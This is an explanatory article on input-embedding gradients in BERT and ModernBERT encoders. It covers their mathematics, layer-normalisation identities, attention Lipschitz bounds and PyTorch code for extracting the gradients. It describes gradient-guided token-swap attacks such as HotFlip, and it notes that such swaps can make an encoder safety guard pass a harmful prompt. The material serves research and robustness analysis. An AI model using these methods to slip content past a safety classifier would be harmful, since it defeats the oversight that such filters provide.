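# Input-embedding gradients in BERT-style and modern encoder models, and their use in attacks and probing

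## Tokens, embedding vectors and gradients in encoder models

An encoder model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a vector (a long list of numbers) for each word or piece of a word. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google released in October 2018. ModernBERT, an open successor from Answer.AI, LightOn and several partners, followed in December 2024. People use these models to classify texts and search large collections, and neither model writes text as a chatbot does.

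An encoder first replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with a vector from a large table. The input-embedding gradient measures how the model's output, or its error, would change if one of those vectors moved slightly. Anyone with the model's weights can compute it. Researchers use it to find changes to a text that make the model err and to identify which words the model depends on. The central question for both uses is whether the gradient, which describes tiny movements in a continuous space, is a good guide to the effects of changing whole tokens, the only changes possible in a text.

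Large language models have created new uses for encoders. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists three: retrieving documents for a language model to draw on, filtering training text for language models, and scoring outputs for reinforcement learning. Encoders do this work well and need little enough compute to run over enormous amounts of text. In Ettin, a matched comparison summarised in *NeoMME* (2026), encoders outperformed decoders (the left-to-right models behind chatbots) at classification and search but did worse at generating text.

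Some of these jobs involve safety. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder that screens a chatbot's prompts and replies for harmful content. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 87.7 on harmful prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best competing guard, a 7-billion-parameter decoder. An attacker who can make such an encoder classify a harmful prompt as safe can get that prompt past it.

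### One sentence through the model

A tokeniser is a program that cuts text into tokens and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. When the programmer Simon Willison tried ModernBERT on its release, he found that "door" is token 3369, "window" is 3497, "office" is 3906 and "gate" is 7394. Each of these tokens includes the space before the word. The tokeniser splits rare words into several tokens. If every word in "He walked to the door." has its own vocabulary entry, the sentence becomes six tokens, counting the full stop. The tokeniser also adds a classification token at the start and a separator at the end, making eight.

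The model then looks up each token in the embedding table, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. For "door", it copies row 3369. In the smaller ModernBERT, each row holds 768 numbers. With 50,368 rows, the table has about 38.7 million numbers, roughly a quarter of the model's 149 million parameters. The eight rows for this sentence are its input embeddings, 6,144 numbers in all, and they are the only information the rest of the network receives about which words the text contains.

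The vectors then pass through a stack of attention layers. In each layer, every position takes in a weighted mixture of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors, and a small feed-forward network transforms the result. An encoder's attention runs in both directions, so the vector at "walked" can draw on the later word "door" as well as the earlier word "He". By the last layer, the vector at each position depends on the whole sentence.

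The encoder's output layer depends on the task. For classification, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) multiplies the final vector at the classification token by a small new matrix W with one row per label. This gives one raw score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a two-way choice, such as harmful against harmless, W has only 1,536 entries in the smaller BERT. The masked-word head, used in the model's original training, produces a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. That training picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a special mask token, and had the model predict the originals from the words on either side.

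Willison's test used this second head to predict the masked last word of "He walked to the door". ModernBERT ranked "door" first, followed by "office" (probability about 0.038), "library" (0.028), "gate" (0.022) and "window" (0.020).

### Loss, gradient and backpropagation

Training needs a measure of error, which goes by the name of loss. Encoders mostly use the cross-entropy loss:

L = −log p(y)

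Here p(y) is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer y. If the hidden word in Willison's sentence had been "office", the loss would be −log 0.038, or about 3.27. For "window" it would be about 3.90, since the model gave that word a lower probability. A model that gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

A derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as one number changes and all the others stay fixed. A gradient is a list of these rates, one for each number that can change. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training repeatedly moves the model's weights a small step in the opposite direction.

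Backpropagation is the procedure that computes the gradient. A forward pass through the network is a long chain of simple operations, and calculus supplies the derivative of each. The program starts at the loss and works backwards, multiplying these derivatives together by the chain rule. The first step is easy to write down. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the raw score of a token v is

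p(v) − 1 if v is the right answer, and p(v) otherwise.

If "office" is the right answer, the derivative of the loss with respect to its raw score is about −0.962, so raising that score would lower the loss. The derivative for "window" is +0.020. The program uses these derivatives to compute how the loss changes with the final vectors, then with the vectors one layer down, and so on to the bottom of the stack.

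A cruder method is to nudge each input number in turn and rerun the whole network, which takes 6,144 extra runs for this sentence. Backpropagation computes all 6,144 derivatives in one backward pass, using a small multiple of the compute needed for one forward pass. This makes the gradient attractive to attackers and analysts, even if it turns out to be only a rough guide.

### Why the vector has a derivative and the index has none

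A derivative is the limit of a function's rate of change as the change in its input shrinks towards zero. Token numbers cannot change by less than 1, so there is no token 3369.5. Their order also carries no useful meaning. "Window" comes 128 places after "door", and "office" comes 409 places after "window", but "window" is not partway in meaning between the other two. If fractions were rounded to the nearest whole number, the loss would be flat between jumps, and its derivative would be useless because it would be zero almost everywhere.

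Each of the 768 entries in a token's embedding vector can change by any amount, however small, and every later operation (matrix multiplication, softmax, normalisation) is differentiable. Backpropagation can therefore compute a gradient for the vector, but not for the discrete token ID used to look it up.

Ordinary training already computes the input gradient. Devlin and colleagues fine-tune all of BERT's parameters end to end, including the embedding table. The table enters the computation only through the vectors at each position, so backpropagation must compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those vectors before it can correct the table. No encoder needs a special feature to supply the input gradient, though the software may need an instruction to keep it.

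The embedding table has only 50,368 vectors in a continuous 768-dimensional space, so a small move away from the vector for "door" almost certainly doesn't land on another token's vector. The gradient accurately describes the effect of that small move, but it isn't guaranteed to predict the effect of replacing "door" with "window".

### The one-hot view

Mathematicians often write the lookup as a multiplication. Let xᵢ be a one-hot vector for position i, with a 1 at the token's vocabulary index and 0 in the other 50,367 places. If E is the embedding table, the input embedding is

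eᵢ = Eᵀxᵢ

because the zeros wipe out every row but one. Programmers rarely carry out this multiplication. A comment in the code of TensorLayer, a deep-learning library, explains that slicing the matrix directly is better "for the sake of speed". Google's own BERT code, in a copy on GitVerse, offers both methods: the one-hot product is much faster on Google's TPU chips, and the lookup is faster on ordinary processors and graphics cards. The answers are the same either way.

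The point of the rewriting is that xᵢ, unlike an index, is a list of numbers that one can imagine changing gradually, say to 0.9 of "door" and 0.1 of "window". Write gᵢ for the input-embedding gradient, the derivatives of L with respect to eᵢ. The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂xᵢ = E gᵢ

which is a list of 50,368 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for token v is the dot product of its row Eᵥ with gᵢ (multiply matching entries and add up). One backward sweep and one matrix multiplication thus attach a number to every word that could stand at position i, and differences between these numbers estimate the effect of swapping one token for another. A mixture of 0.9 "door" and 0.1 "window" is still no text, however. The one-hot view makes the gap between the continuous and the discrete easier to write down, and leaves it as wide as before.

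### The gradient at a position and the gradient of a table row

It is easy to confuse gᵢ with the gradient of the embedding table itself, since software reports both under similar names. They differ as soon as a token occurs twice. In "He walked to the gate by the library", the token "the" stands at two positions, and both use the same row. Moving that row would move both vectors together, so the gradient of the row is a sum:

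∂L/∂Eᵥ = the sum of gᵢ over all positions i at which token v stands.

If one entry of the gradient is +0.3 at the first "the" and −0.3 at the second, that entry is zero in the gradient of their shared embedding row, even though the loss is sensitive to both occurrences. Training uses the sum because there is only one row to adjust. Replacing the second "the", or measuring how much it matters, requires the gradient at that position alone. Training also sums contributions from every text in a batch, which makes the effect of any one occurrence even harder to recover from the row's gradient.

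The masked-word head also affects the embedding table's gradient, because many models reuse the table as the head's last layer. *Rethinking Embedding Coupling in Pre-Trained Language Models* calls this reuse, known as weight tying, standard practice. In the usual library code for BERT, the two are the same object in memory, according to an answer in the forum thread *BERT embeddings for padding token not 0?*. The raw score of token v is then the dot product of Eᵥ with a vector h computed at the masked position, plus a constant. Each masked position therefore adds a second term to the row's gradient, which is (p(v) − 1)h for the correct token and p(v)h for every other token. All 50,368 rows receive such a term, including those of tokens that don't appear in the text. The gradient gᵢ does not include this term, because it is taken only with respect to the vector that enters the network at position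 i. A classification head has its own matrix, so it does not add a second term to the embedding table's gradient.

### BERT and ModernBERT compared

Most of the older experiments with input gradients used BERT or a close relative. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, which changed several parts of the design. Some of these changes affect what the gradient refers to.

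| | BERT (2018) | ModernBERT (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 12 layers, 110 million parameters | 22 layers, 149 million parameters |
| Larger model | 24 layers, 340 million parameters | 28 layers, 395 million parameters |
| Vocabulary | 30,000 tokens | 50,368 tokens, 83 of them unused |
| Position information | a learned vector, added to the token's vector | rotary: a rotation inside each attention layer |
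| Longest input | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Reach of attention | whole text in every layer | whole text in every third layer, a 128-token window in the rest |
| Padding | stays in the batch | removed before the lookup |

BERT adds three vectors to form each input embedding: one for the token, one for its position, and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or second of a pair of texts. Because the vectors are added, the gradient is the same with respect to each of them. ModernBERT has no vector for the text pair, and it encodes position inside the attention layers by rotating vectors through an angle that grows with the position. Its input embedding therefore carries only the token's identity. Both models then apply layer normalisation, which discards the embedding's original length and makes the gradient's size harder to interpret.

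In most of ModernBERT's layers, a token can directly affect only tokens within its local attention window, so in a long text the influence of a distant word on the classification token has to pass through the global layers at some point. Gradients follow the same paths in reverse. Hugging Face's *ModernBERT* documentation notes that the classification token does not attend to all tokens of a long sequence in the local layers, and it offers the average over all positions as an alternative input to the classifier. Averaging gives each position a direct route to the output, so the choice can change the gradients as well as the predictions.

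Padding is filler that brings the texts in a batch to equal length. ModernBERT removes it and joins the texts into one long sequence, so a program that collects gradients must keep track of which position belongs to which text. A smaller problem is that the 83 unused tokens have rows in the embedding table, so a search for the best replacement token can select one of them.

BERT is still widely used despite the newer ModernBERT design. *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024), the ModernBERT developers' announcement, reported more than 68 million BERT downloads a month. A live counter at Hugging Face, the company that hosts both models, shows 66.9 million downloads for BERT's small lower-case version, while the collection page *Bringing BERT into modernity via both architecture changes and scaling* shows 4.52 million for the smaller ModernBERT. Park and colleagues kept rotary positions and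 the mix of local and global attention in their 2026 encoders, so findings about how these features affect ModernBERT's gradients should largely carry over to its successors.

### Access, attacks and probing

Computing these gradients requires white-box access, which means having the model's weights. Someone with black-box access can only submit texts and see the outputs. BERT, ModernBERT and GLiGuard are free to download, so everyone has white-box access to them. If a company fine-tunes BERT privately and exposes only the resulting classifier's outputs, outsiders have black-box access to that classifier, but they can still study the public model it was built from.

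An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err, even though a human reader would still give the original answer. For example, if a moderation model flags a threat but passes it after the sender replaces one word with a synonym, the reworded threat is an adversarial example.

Attribution scores each token by how much the output depends on it, and this score can be computed using the gradient at the token's position. Probing tests what information a model holds. One method trains a small classifier to predict a property, such as grammatical number, from the model's vectors. Another searches for a string of tokens that, when added to the input, makes the masked-word head predict a fact.

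## What the mathematics of the encoder says about its input gradients

Suppose an attacker wants to change one token of "He walked to the door." so that a classifier built on ModernBERT makes a mistake. The sentence has six tokens, excluding special tokens, and the attacker could replace each with any of the other 50,367 in the vocabulary. Trying every swap would take 302,202 runs of the model. With the gradient, the attacker can estimate how every swap would change the loss after just one forward and one backward pass. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how the loss curves between the original token's vector and the replacement's, and on what the encoder first does to those vectors.

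### Estimating the effect of a swap

Say that a position holds token a, with embedding vector e_a, and that g is the gradient of the loss L with respect to that vector. Replacing a with b moves the vector by e_b − e_a. Multiplying each entry of g by the distance that the matching entry of the vector moves, and adding up the results, gives the first-order estimate:

predicted change in L = (e_b − e_a)·g

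This would be exact if the loss were linear, so that the gradient stayed the same all the way from e_a to e_b.

The matrix product Eg from the one-hot view contains e_v·g for every token v. Subtracting e_a·g from each entry gives the predicted changes for the whole vocabulary. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) omits the subtraction because it shifts every candidate at a position by the same amount and so can't affect which one ranks first. The subtraction does matter when comparing estimates across positions, since e_a·g differs from one position to the next.

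*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the same estimate to fool a character-level classifier. It represented a swap as a change to the one-hot vector, with −1 at the old symbol a and +1 at the new symbol b, and took the derivative of the loss in that direction. Since the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector is Eg, this derivative is the entry of Eg for b minus the entry for a, which is again (e_b − e_a)·g.

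An attacker who swaps several tokens cannot simply add up the separate estimates, because the loss is not linear. In an encoder, every position depends on the others, so changing "walked" also changes the gradient at "door". Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recompute the gradient after each change. Their beam search keeps the b most promising altered texts at every step, so making r changes takes on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. With a beam of 10 and three changes, that is about 30 of each. Computing the exact loss for every possible change would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary.

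### A worked example

Suppose a model's token vectors have only two entries. The current token's vector is e_a = (1, 0), and the gradient is g = (0.2, −0.5).

The candidate (0, 1) has displacement (−1, 1), so the predicted change in the loss is −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7. The candidate (2, −1) has displacement (1, −1), so its predicted change is 0.2 + 0.5 = +0.7. An attacker who wants to raise the loss would choose (2, −1).

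Now let the loss curve. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the vector moves. With d for the displacement e_b − e_a, a better approximation is

change in L ≈ d·g + ½ dᵀHd

Suppose that H = −I everywhere, where I is the identity matrix. The approximation is then exact, and the second term equals minus half the squared distance between the two vectors. The table adds a third candidate close to the current token.

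| Candidate | Distance from e_a | First-order estimate | Second-order term | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1.41 | −0.70 | −1.00 | −1.70 |
| (2, −1) | 1.41 | +0.70 | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| (1.2, −0.2) | 0.28 | +0.14 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The swap to (2, −1) lowers the loss by 0.3, so the estimate has the wrong sign. The nearby candidate has a much smaller estimate, but it is the only one of the three that helps the attacker.

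The gradient is accurate near e_a. At a fraction t of the way to (2, −1), the loss has changed by 0.7t − t². It rises until t = 0.35, then falls, returning to its starting value at t = 0.7 and continuing down. An attacker who could move the vector freely would stop at t = 0.35. No token has its vector there, so an attacker who has to produce text must go all the way to (2, −1) or choose another token.

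### Why distance weakens the estimate

In general, the first-order estimate differs from the true change by at most ½M|d|², where M is the largest absolute curvature along the straight line from e_a to e_b. The size of the estimate is at most |g||d|. Doubling the distance therefore doubles the limit on the estimate but, for the same M, quadruples the limit on the error. If a token is close enough, the estimate is larger than the error, unless the gradient is zero in that direction. For a distant token, the error may be larger.

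The actual error can be smaller than this limit, so the estimate for a distant token can still be accurate if the loss is nearly linear in its direction. But nothing in training makes that likely. Almost every point on the line between the embeddings of "door" and "window" matches no token, so training does little to make the model behave smoothly there.

Choosing the token with the highest estimate makes the problem worse, because it favors tokens for which the limit on the error is loosest. The estimate equals |d||g| times the cosine of the angle between the displacement d and the gradient g, so among tokens in the same direction, the furthest one always ranks first. This is not visible in the one-hot description, because any two one-hot vectors are √2 apart, however far apart the tokens' embeddings are.

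For this reason, Wallace and colleagues use the estimate, which they call imperfect, as a filter. They take the 50 best-scoring tokens at each position, run the model with each, and keep whichever gives the lowest true value of the loss that their attack minimises. For the six tokens of "He walked to the door." this would take 300 runs per round. They report that checking many candidates, at least 10, is critical to strong results. This is indirect evidence that the top-scoring token is often not the best one, though good ones do rank near the top. The finding comes from translation models, however, and a classifier built on an encoder could behave differently.

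Some of the curvature comes from the loss function alone. If a two-way classifier prefers the right label by a margin of 6 in its raw scores, its cross-entropy loss is about 0.0025, and the loss initially rises at a rate of about 0.0025 per unit of margin lost. If a swap then reduces the margin by 8, the label flips. Even if the margin changes linearly, the first-order estimate of the increase in loss is about 0.02, while the actual increase is about 2.12, more than a hundred times as much.

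Taking the gradient of the margin instead of the loss removes this part of the error. With two classes, this doesn't change the ranking of swaps in a given text, because the two gradients point along the same line. It does change the size of the estimates, which matters if they are used to measure how vulnerable a classifier is. With the loss gradient, a very confident classifier can appear insensitive to every swap even when a single swap would change its answer.

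### Layer normalisation and the length of a vector

The layer normalisation that BERT and ModernBERT apply before their first attention layer turns an input vector x into

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

The mean and variance are taken over the 768 entries of x. The learned gains γ multiply the entries one by one, and β is a learned constant that some models omit. The small number ε prevents division by zero.

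Ignore ε for the moment. Doubling x doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the output stays as it was. The same goes for any positive factor c. Everything later in the network depends on x only through this output, so L(cx) = L(x). As a function of c, the loss is a flat line, and its derivative is zero. By the chain rule, that derivative at c = 1 is the dot product of x with the gradient of the loss:

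x·∇L = 0

In ModernBERT, x is the token's own vector from the embedding table. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common attribution score, therefore gives almost exactly zero at every token's raw vector, whether or not the classifier depends on that token. The gradient is still correct, because this product measures only the effect of stretching the token's vector, and stretching it leaves the loss unchanged.

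Adding the same number to all 768 entries also leaves the output unchanged, so the entries of the gradient sum to zero. Differentiating L(cx) = L(x) with respect to x shows that the gradient at cx is the gradient at x divided by c. Halving every entry of a vector therefore doubles the gradient, even though the output stays the same. A large gradient at some position may only mean that the token there has a short vector.

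For ModernBERT, the identity also simplifies the swap estimate (e_b − e_a)·g to about e_b·g, because e_a·g is about zero. If a token c has a vector exactly twice b's, normalisation turns both into the same vector, so swapping in either token has the same effect, but c's estimate is double b's. The estimate can therefore rank one token above another only because its vector is longer.

A remedy, at least for ModernBERT, is to normalise every row of the embedding table in advance and compute the estimate with the gradient taken just after the normalisation. Tokens whose embeddings differ only in length then get the same score. This does not correct errors caused by the curvature of the later layers.

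### Word, position and segment in BERT

BERT's case is different because its normalisation acts on a sum. If w is the word's vector, p the position vector and s the segment vector (the one that marks the first or second text of a pair), then x = w + p + s. The identity holds for the sum, so

w·g = −(p + s)·g

All three vectors have the same gradient g, so the word's score is the negative of the combined score of the position and segment vectors, and can be nonzero.

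For example, suppose the vectors have three entries, with w = (1, 3, 1) and p + s = (0, −1, 2), which add up to (1, 2, 3). The gradient must be perpendicular to (1, 2, 3) and its entries must sum to zero, so it is a multiple of (1, −2, 1). If g = (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), the word's score is 0.1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.4, and the position and segment vectors together have a score of +0.4.

The −0.4 probably doesn't measure anything about the word. Adding a fixed vector v to every row of BERT's word table and subtracting it from both rows of the segment table leaves every sum w + p + s unchanged, so a classifier built on the model gives the same output for every text. But the word's score changes by v·g. A word can therefore have different scores in two models that behave identically, which is a serious defect in a measure of what a model depends on. The swap estimate doesn't have this defect, because v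 cancels when one word vector is subtracted from another.

### Checking the identities against the code

These results depend on the order of operations. The embedding class in Hugging Face's *modeling bert*, a modified copy of the widely used library code, follows the order the derivation assumes: it looks up the word vector, adds the segment and position vectors, and applies layer normalisation and then dropout.

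ModernBERT's embedding step "also does layer normalization and dropout", according to a commit message reproduced in SemanticDiff's *Add inputs_embeds param to ModernBertModel*. The change lets a user supply vectors directly, and those vectors pass through both operations. A separate version of ModernBERT's forward pass, hosted at Hugging Face, calls the embedding step first and then passes the rotary position information to the attention layers. The model adds no position vector to the token's vector before normalisation, as the identity for ModernBERT requires.

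Dropout sets random entries to zero during training. This makes the loss vary from run to run, leaving no single function to differentiate, so the derivations assume dropout is off. The identity x·∇L = 0 would still hold for any one random draw, since both programs apply this dropout after the normalisation. A swap estimate would be much less useful, because two runs on the same text would give different results. ModernBERT's default dropout rates for embeddings, attention and feed-forward layers are all zero, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*.

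Not every encoder in the family normalises at this point. The code for FlexBERT, a configurable design, normalises the embeddings only if a setting is turned on. With the setting off, the vector reaches the rest of the network at its original length, so the argument fails.

The constant ε needs more care in ModernBERT than in BERT. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the exact result with ε included. In their formula, the total of gradient times input before the normalisation equals the total after it (leaving aside γ and β) multiplied by

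1 − Var(x) / (ε + Var(x)), which is the same as ε / (ε + Var(x))

ModernBERT's default ε is 0.00001. If the entries of a token's vector have a standard deviation of 0.02, the default starting scale for the model's weights, their variance is 0.0004 and about 2.4% of the score remains. A TensorFlow version of BERT at Code Climate sets ε to 10⁻¹², which would leave only about 2.5 billionths of the score at the same variance. So the cancellation is practically exact in BERT but only approximate in ModernBERT. The fraction that remains in ModernBERT depends on the variance of the trained vectors, since training moves them away from their starting scale.

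### What Ali and colleagues add

Ali and colleagues reached this formula while looking for attribution scores that satisfy conservation, meaning that the scores of all the inputs add up to the model's output. They traced gradient times input down through a transformer one operation at a time to find where the total changes. Layer normalisation never conserves the total, and almost all of it disappears when ε is small compared with the variance. They call this a "relevance collapse".

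Their explanation defines the mean and variance over a channel's activations and uses the token count in the centring step, whereas BERT's code normalises each token's vector separately. The algebra is the same in both cases because it only requires that the numbers being normalised share a mean and variance.

Their remedy is to treat the square root in the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient. The normalisation then becomes linear, and the score after it passes back undiminished. In code, this takes one call to "detach". They also treat the attention weights as constants, because these weights depend on the vectors they multiply, which breaks conservation too.

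In a check on two trained models, one for the sentiment of film reviews and one for handwritten digits, the sum of the modified scores followed the output much more closely than the sum of the ordinary scores. For the digits, the ordinary sums moved in almost the opposite direction to the output. The modified sums still differed slightly from the output, which Ali and colleagues attribute to constant terms that belong to no input.

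However, the modified gradient is no longer the derivative of the loss, because it ignores how the denominator and the attention weights change when a vector moves. A real swap changes both. The modified gradient may explain an output better, but an attacker who used it in the swap estimate would get the wrong rate of change even for an infinitesimal move. A set of scores can therefore conserve the output without predicting the effect of a swap.

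Gradient times input also depends on where the analyst reads the vector. In ModernBERT, the product is close to zero before the embedding normalisation but can take any value just after it, so two analysts could get entirely different scores from the same model, text and formula.

### Worst-case bounds on attention

The gradient describes how the loss changes near one input, while a Lipschitz constant limits how fast it can change anywhere. The constant is the smallest number K such that changing the input by any amount changes the output by at most K times that amount. If the loss had a known constant K, a swap could change it by no more than K|e_b − e_a|, however much the loss curved between the two embeddings. With a small enough K, one could prove that no swap within a certain distance would change a classifier's answer.

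For attention, no such constant exists over all possible inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved this for dot-product attention, the standard kind, in which the attention weight between two positions depends on the dot product of their vectors after learned transformations. The simplest case shows why. Let each token's vector be a single number, let the learned weights equal 1, and give three tokens the values 0, t and −t. At the position with value 0, every dot product is zero, so attention is uniform and the output is the mean of the three values. Kim and colleagues' formula for how fast that output changes, as the position's own value moves away from 0, reduces to

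Var(0, t, −t) + 1/3 = 2t²/3 + 1/3

The rate is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10, and 6,667 for t = 100. Since t has no upper limit, no single K bounds the rate for every input.

The same example shows that the swap estimate can be much too large. If t = 100 and the first value moves from 0 to 0.05, the gradient estimate of the rise in output is about 333. The true rise is about 99, which is close to the maximum possible because the output is a weighted average of the inputs and cannot exceed 100. By then almost all the attention weight is on one token, so further movement has little effect. A very steep gradient in attention can therefore be accurate only over a very short distance.

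Real encoders don't receive arbitrarily large inputs, because the vocabulary is finite and an attention layer that follows a layer normalisation receives vectors of limited length. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) concludes that the lack of a global bound is not a significant limitation in practice. It cites a 2024 result by Castin and colleagues that if all input vectors lie within a ball of radius r, a single attention head has a finite Lipschitz constant, with an upper bound that depends on the learned weights.

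Kim and colleagues had already seen why that may not help much. A constant can exist but be too large to be useful. Each layer also has its own range of inputs, which depends on the weights of the layers before it. Both conclusions are correct, but Kim's objection matters more for proving a classifier safe from token swaps.

Later surveys don't remove the difficulty. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (February 2026) and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (July 2026) both report local bounds for standard attention, including one that grows with the square root of the sequence length n, up to a constant factor. A square root could arise when all n positions attend almost entirely to one token. Moving that token's vector slightly then moves all n outputs by about the same amount, so the combined change is about √n times as long as the original one. Going from BERT's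 limit of 512 tokens to ModernBERT's 8,192 would multiply such a bound by 4, if everything else stayed equal. Most of ModernBERT's layers attend only within a 128-token window, so the bound for full attention probably overstates their sensitivity.

Combining the layers makes the bounds much looser. The constant for a chain of operations is at most the product of their separate constants. If each of ModernBERT's 22 layers had a constant of only 3, the product would be about 31 billion. Layer normalisation also has a worst case far above an ordinary one. Before the learned gains are applied, it can magnify a small movement by at most 1/√ε, which is about 316 for ModernBERT's ε and one million for BERT's. It reaches this limit only when all the entries of a vector are equal. When the entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, the factor is about 50 in both models.

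Kim and colleagues also designed an attention layer that does have a global bound. It compares vectors by their squared distance instead of their dot product, and applies the same learned matrix to both vectors. The bound grows with the length of the text, though only logarithmically on one of their two measures of size. Small models with this layer did slightly worse than standard ones at predicting the characters of a text. BERT and ModernBERT use the dot product, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

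The error of the swap estimate depends on how fast the gradient changes, whereas a Lipschitz constant K, even a tight one, limits only how fast the loss can change. K alone therefore implies only that the error is at most 2K|d|, twice the largest change in loss that a swap over the distance |d| could cause.

### How large the errors are on real text

The size of the errors for an actual sentence can't be derived mathematically, because it depends on the distances between trained token vectors and on the curvature of the trained network along the lines between them, and both differ from model to model. The errors are fairly easy to measure, though. One gradient gives the estimates for every replacement of "door", and getting the true changes takes 50,367 further runs, or a few hundred for a random sample.

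How much error is tolerable depends on what the gradient is used for. An attacker who tests 50 candidates needs only one good token among them, and can tolerate wrong signs and badly wrong sizes for the rest. Someone who takes a single gradient as a measure of how much the model depends on a word runs no such test, so they have no way to catch the error.

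## What software records show about getting the gradient in practice

Training an encoder already produces the input-embedding gradient, so the user only has to tell the software to keep it. Most researchers do this with PyTorch, which records every operation of the forward pass for backpropagation, and Hugging Face's model library, Transformers. The library's code changes, documentation and bug reports show several ways in which a few apparently correct lines of code can return no gradient or the wrong one.

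### Three ways to obtain it

The most direct way is to do the table lookup by hand and pass the vectors to the model through an argument called `inputs_embeds`, in place of the token numbers:

```python
model.eval()                              # dropout off
model.requires_grad_(False)               # skip the weights' gradients
table = model.get_input_embeddings().weight

vecs = table[ids].detach().requires_grad_(True)
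out = model(inputs_embeds=vecs, attention_mask=mask)
margin = out.logits[0, 0] - out.logits[0, 1]
g, = torch.autograd.grad(margin, vecs)
```

Here `ids` holds the token numbers of one text, `mask` marks the positions that contain text rather than padding, and `margin` is the difference between a two-way classifier's raw scores. For "He walked to the door.", the result `g` has eight rows of 768 numbers, one row per token.

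The second way uses a hook, a small function that PyTorch runs whenever a chosen part of the network produces its output. The user passes token numbers as usual, and the hook keeps hold of the vectors as they leave the embedding table:

```python
def keep(module, inputs, output):
    output.requires_grad_(True)
    output.retain_grad()
    saved["vecs"] = output

saved = {}
handle = model.get_input_embeddings().register_forward_hook(keep)
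```

After a forward and a backward pass, the gradient is in `saved["vecs"].grad`. It has a separate row for each position, unlike the embedding table's gradient.

The third way builds the one-hot matrix explicitly, multiplies it by the table and passes on the product:

```python
x = torch.nn.functional.one_hot(ids, len(table))
x = x.to(table.dtype).requires_grad_(True)
out = model(inputs_embeds=x @ table, attention_mask=mask)
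```

Row i of the gradient with respect to `x` is then the E gᵢ of the one-hot view.

| Method | Where it reads the gradient | Numbers per position in ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| `inputs_embeds` | at the token's raw vector, before normalisation | 768 |
| Hook on the embedding table | at the same point | 768 |
| One-hot matrix | one step earlier, at the choice of token | 50,368 |
| Hook on the whole embedding step | after normalisation and dropout | 768 |

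The mistake in the last row is easy to make because the embedding table and the step that contains it have similar names in the code. The first entry in the model's optional list of hidden states is also the output of the whole step. The choice matters because gradient times input gives different scores before and after normalisation.

A hook works well for only reading the gradient, because it leaves the model's normal input path unchanged. But older versions of the library automatically compiled parts of ModernBERT on suitable machines, and PyTorch may ignore a hook added after compilation. Setting `reference_compile` to False avoids this. `inputs_embeds` is usually more convenient for changing the vectors and running the model on the result, as in the ModernBERT optimisation experiment in the next section.

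### Models that did not accept vectors

ModernBERT initially had no `inputs_embeds` argument, which caused an error for a user who had connected it to a text-generating decoder. The user described the error in the forum thread *ModernBert in Encoder-Decoder -> "got an unexpected keyword argument 'inputs_embeds'* and later reported that a change to the library had fixed it.

The first version of that change, number 35373, let supplied vectors replace the whole embedding step, including normalisation and dropout, according to the commit message at SemanticDiff. The final version corrects this and raises an error if the user provides both token IDs and vectors, or neither. The fault would have been less visible because, without normalisation, the model would still have returned an output and a gradient, but for a different function from the one it computes on text.

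Another encoder, Nomic BERT, listed the `inputs_embeds` argument but didn't fully support it. Its code read the length of the text from the token IDs even when the user had supplied vectors instead. jxm removed that line in *add full support for inputs_embeds*. Comparing the model's outputs for the same text, supplied once as token IDs and once as looked-up vectors, catches both kinds of fault. With dropout off, the outputs should agree to within rounding.

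### ModernBERT's missing gradient

warner-benjamin (2024), in *Add ModernBERT to Transformers*, submitted the code that brought the model into the library, and the maintainers merged it on 19 December 2024. Soon afterwards andersonbcdefg, in *bug*, ran ten random tokens through the new model. Every parameter required a gradient, yet the raw scores came back with no gradient and no record of the operation that had produced them. The same program worked with BERT. On GitHub the problem became issue 35386, dated 21 December, where a maintainer called it a bug and pointed to a fix, change 35404.

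The likely cause appears in the review of the original code. ModernBERT removed padding at the start and restored it at the end to give the output the expected shape. A reviewer, Arthur Zucker, asked for "the gradient thing" to be removed, arguing that padding and unpadding do not depend on the model's weights and should never have gradients.

Restoring the padding involves no weights. It only copies numbers into a larger array, and the derivative of each copy with respect to its original is 1. But the copying happens between the weights and the final scores, so the chain rule has to include it. If PyTorch stops recording during that step, nothing earlier in the network gets a gradient from the scores. The output that andersonbcdefg posted fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

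Ordinary training may have hidden the problem. A training program usually passes labels (the right answers) to the model, which returns the loss. If the model computes that loss before it restores the padding, the loss keeps its gradient. The reproduction program passed no labels and used only the scores, as an attacker or analyst often would.

After the fix, the masked-word model's scores still lacked a gradient by default when the user passed labels and ran Flash Attention 2, a fast implementation of attention for graphics cards. Hugging Face documented an option for this case, `repad_logits_with_grad`, which made the model track gradients while it restored the padding. In all other cases the scores had a gradient anyway. With the option off, a user in the affected case could still differentiate the loss, but not the gap between the scores for "door" and "window".

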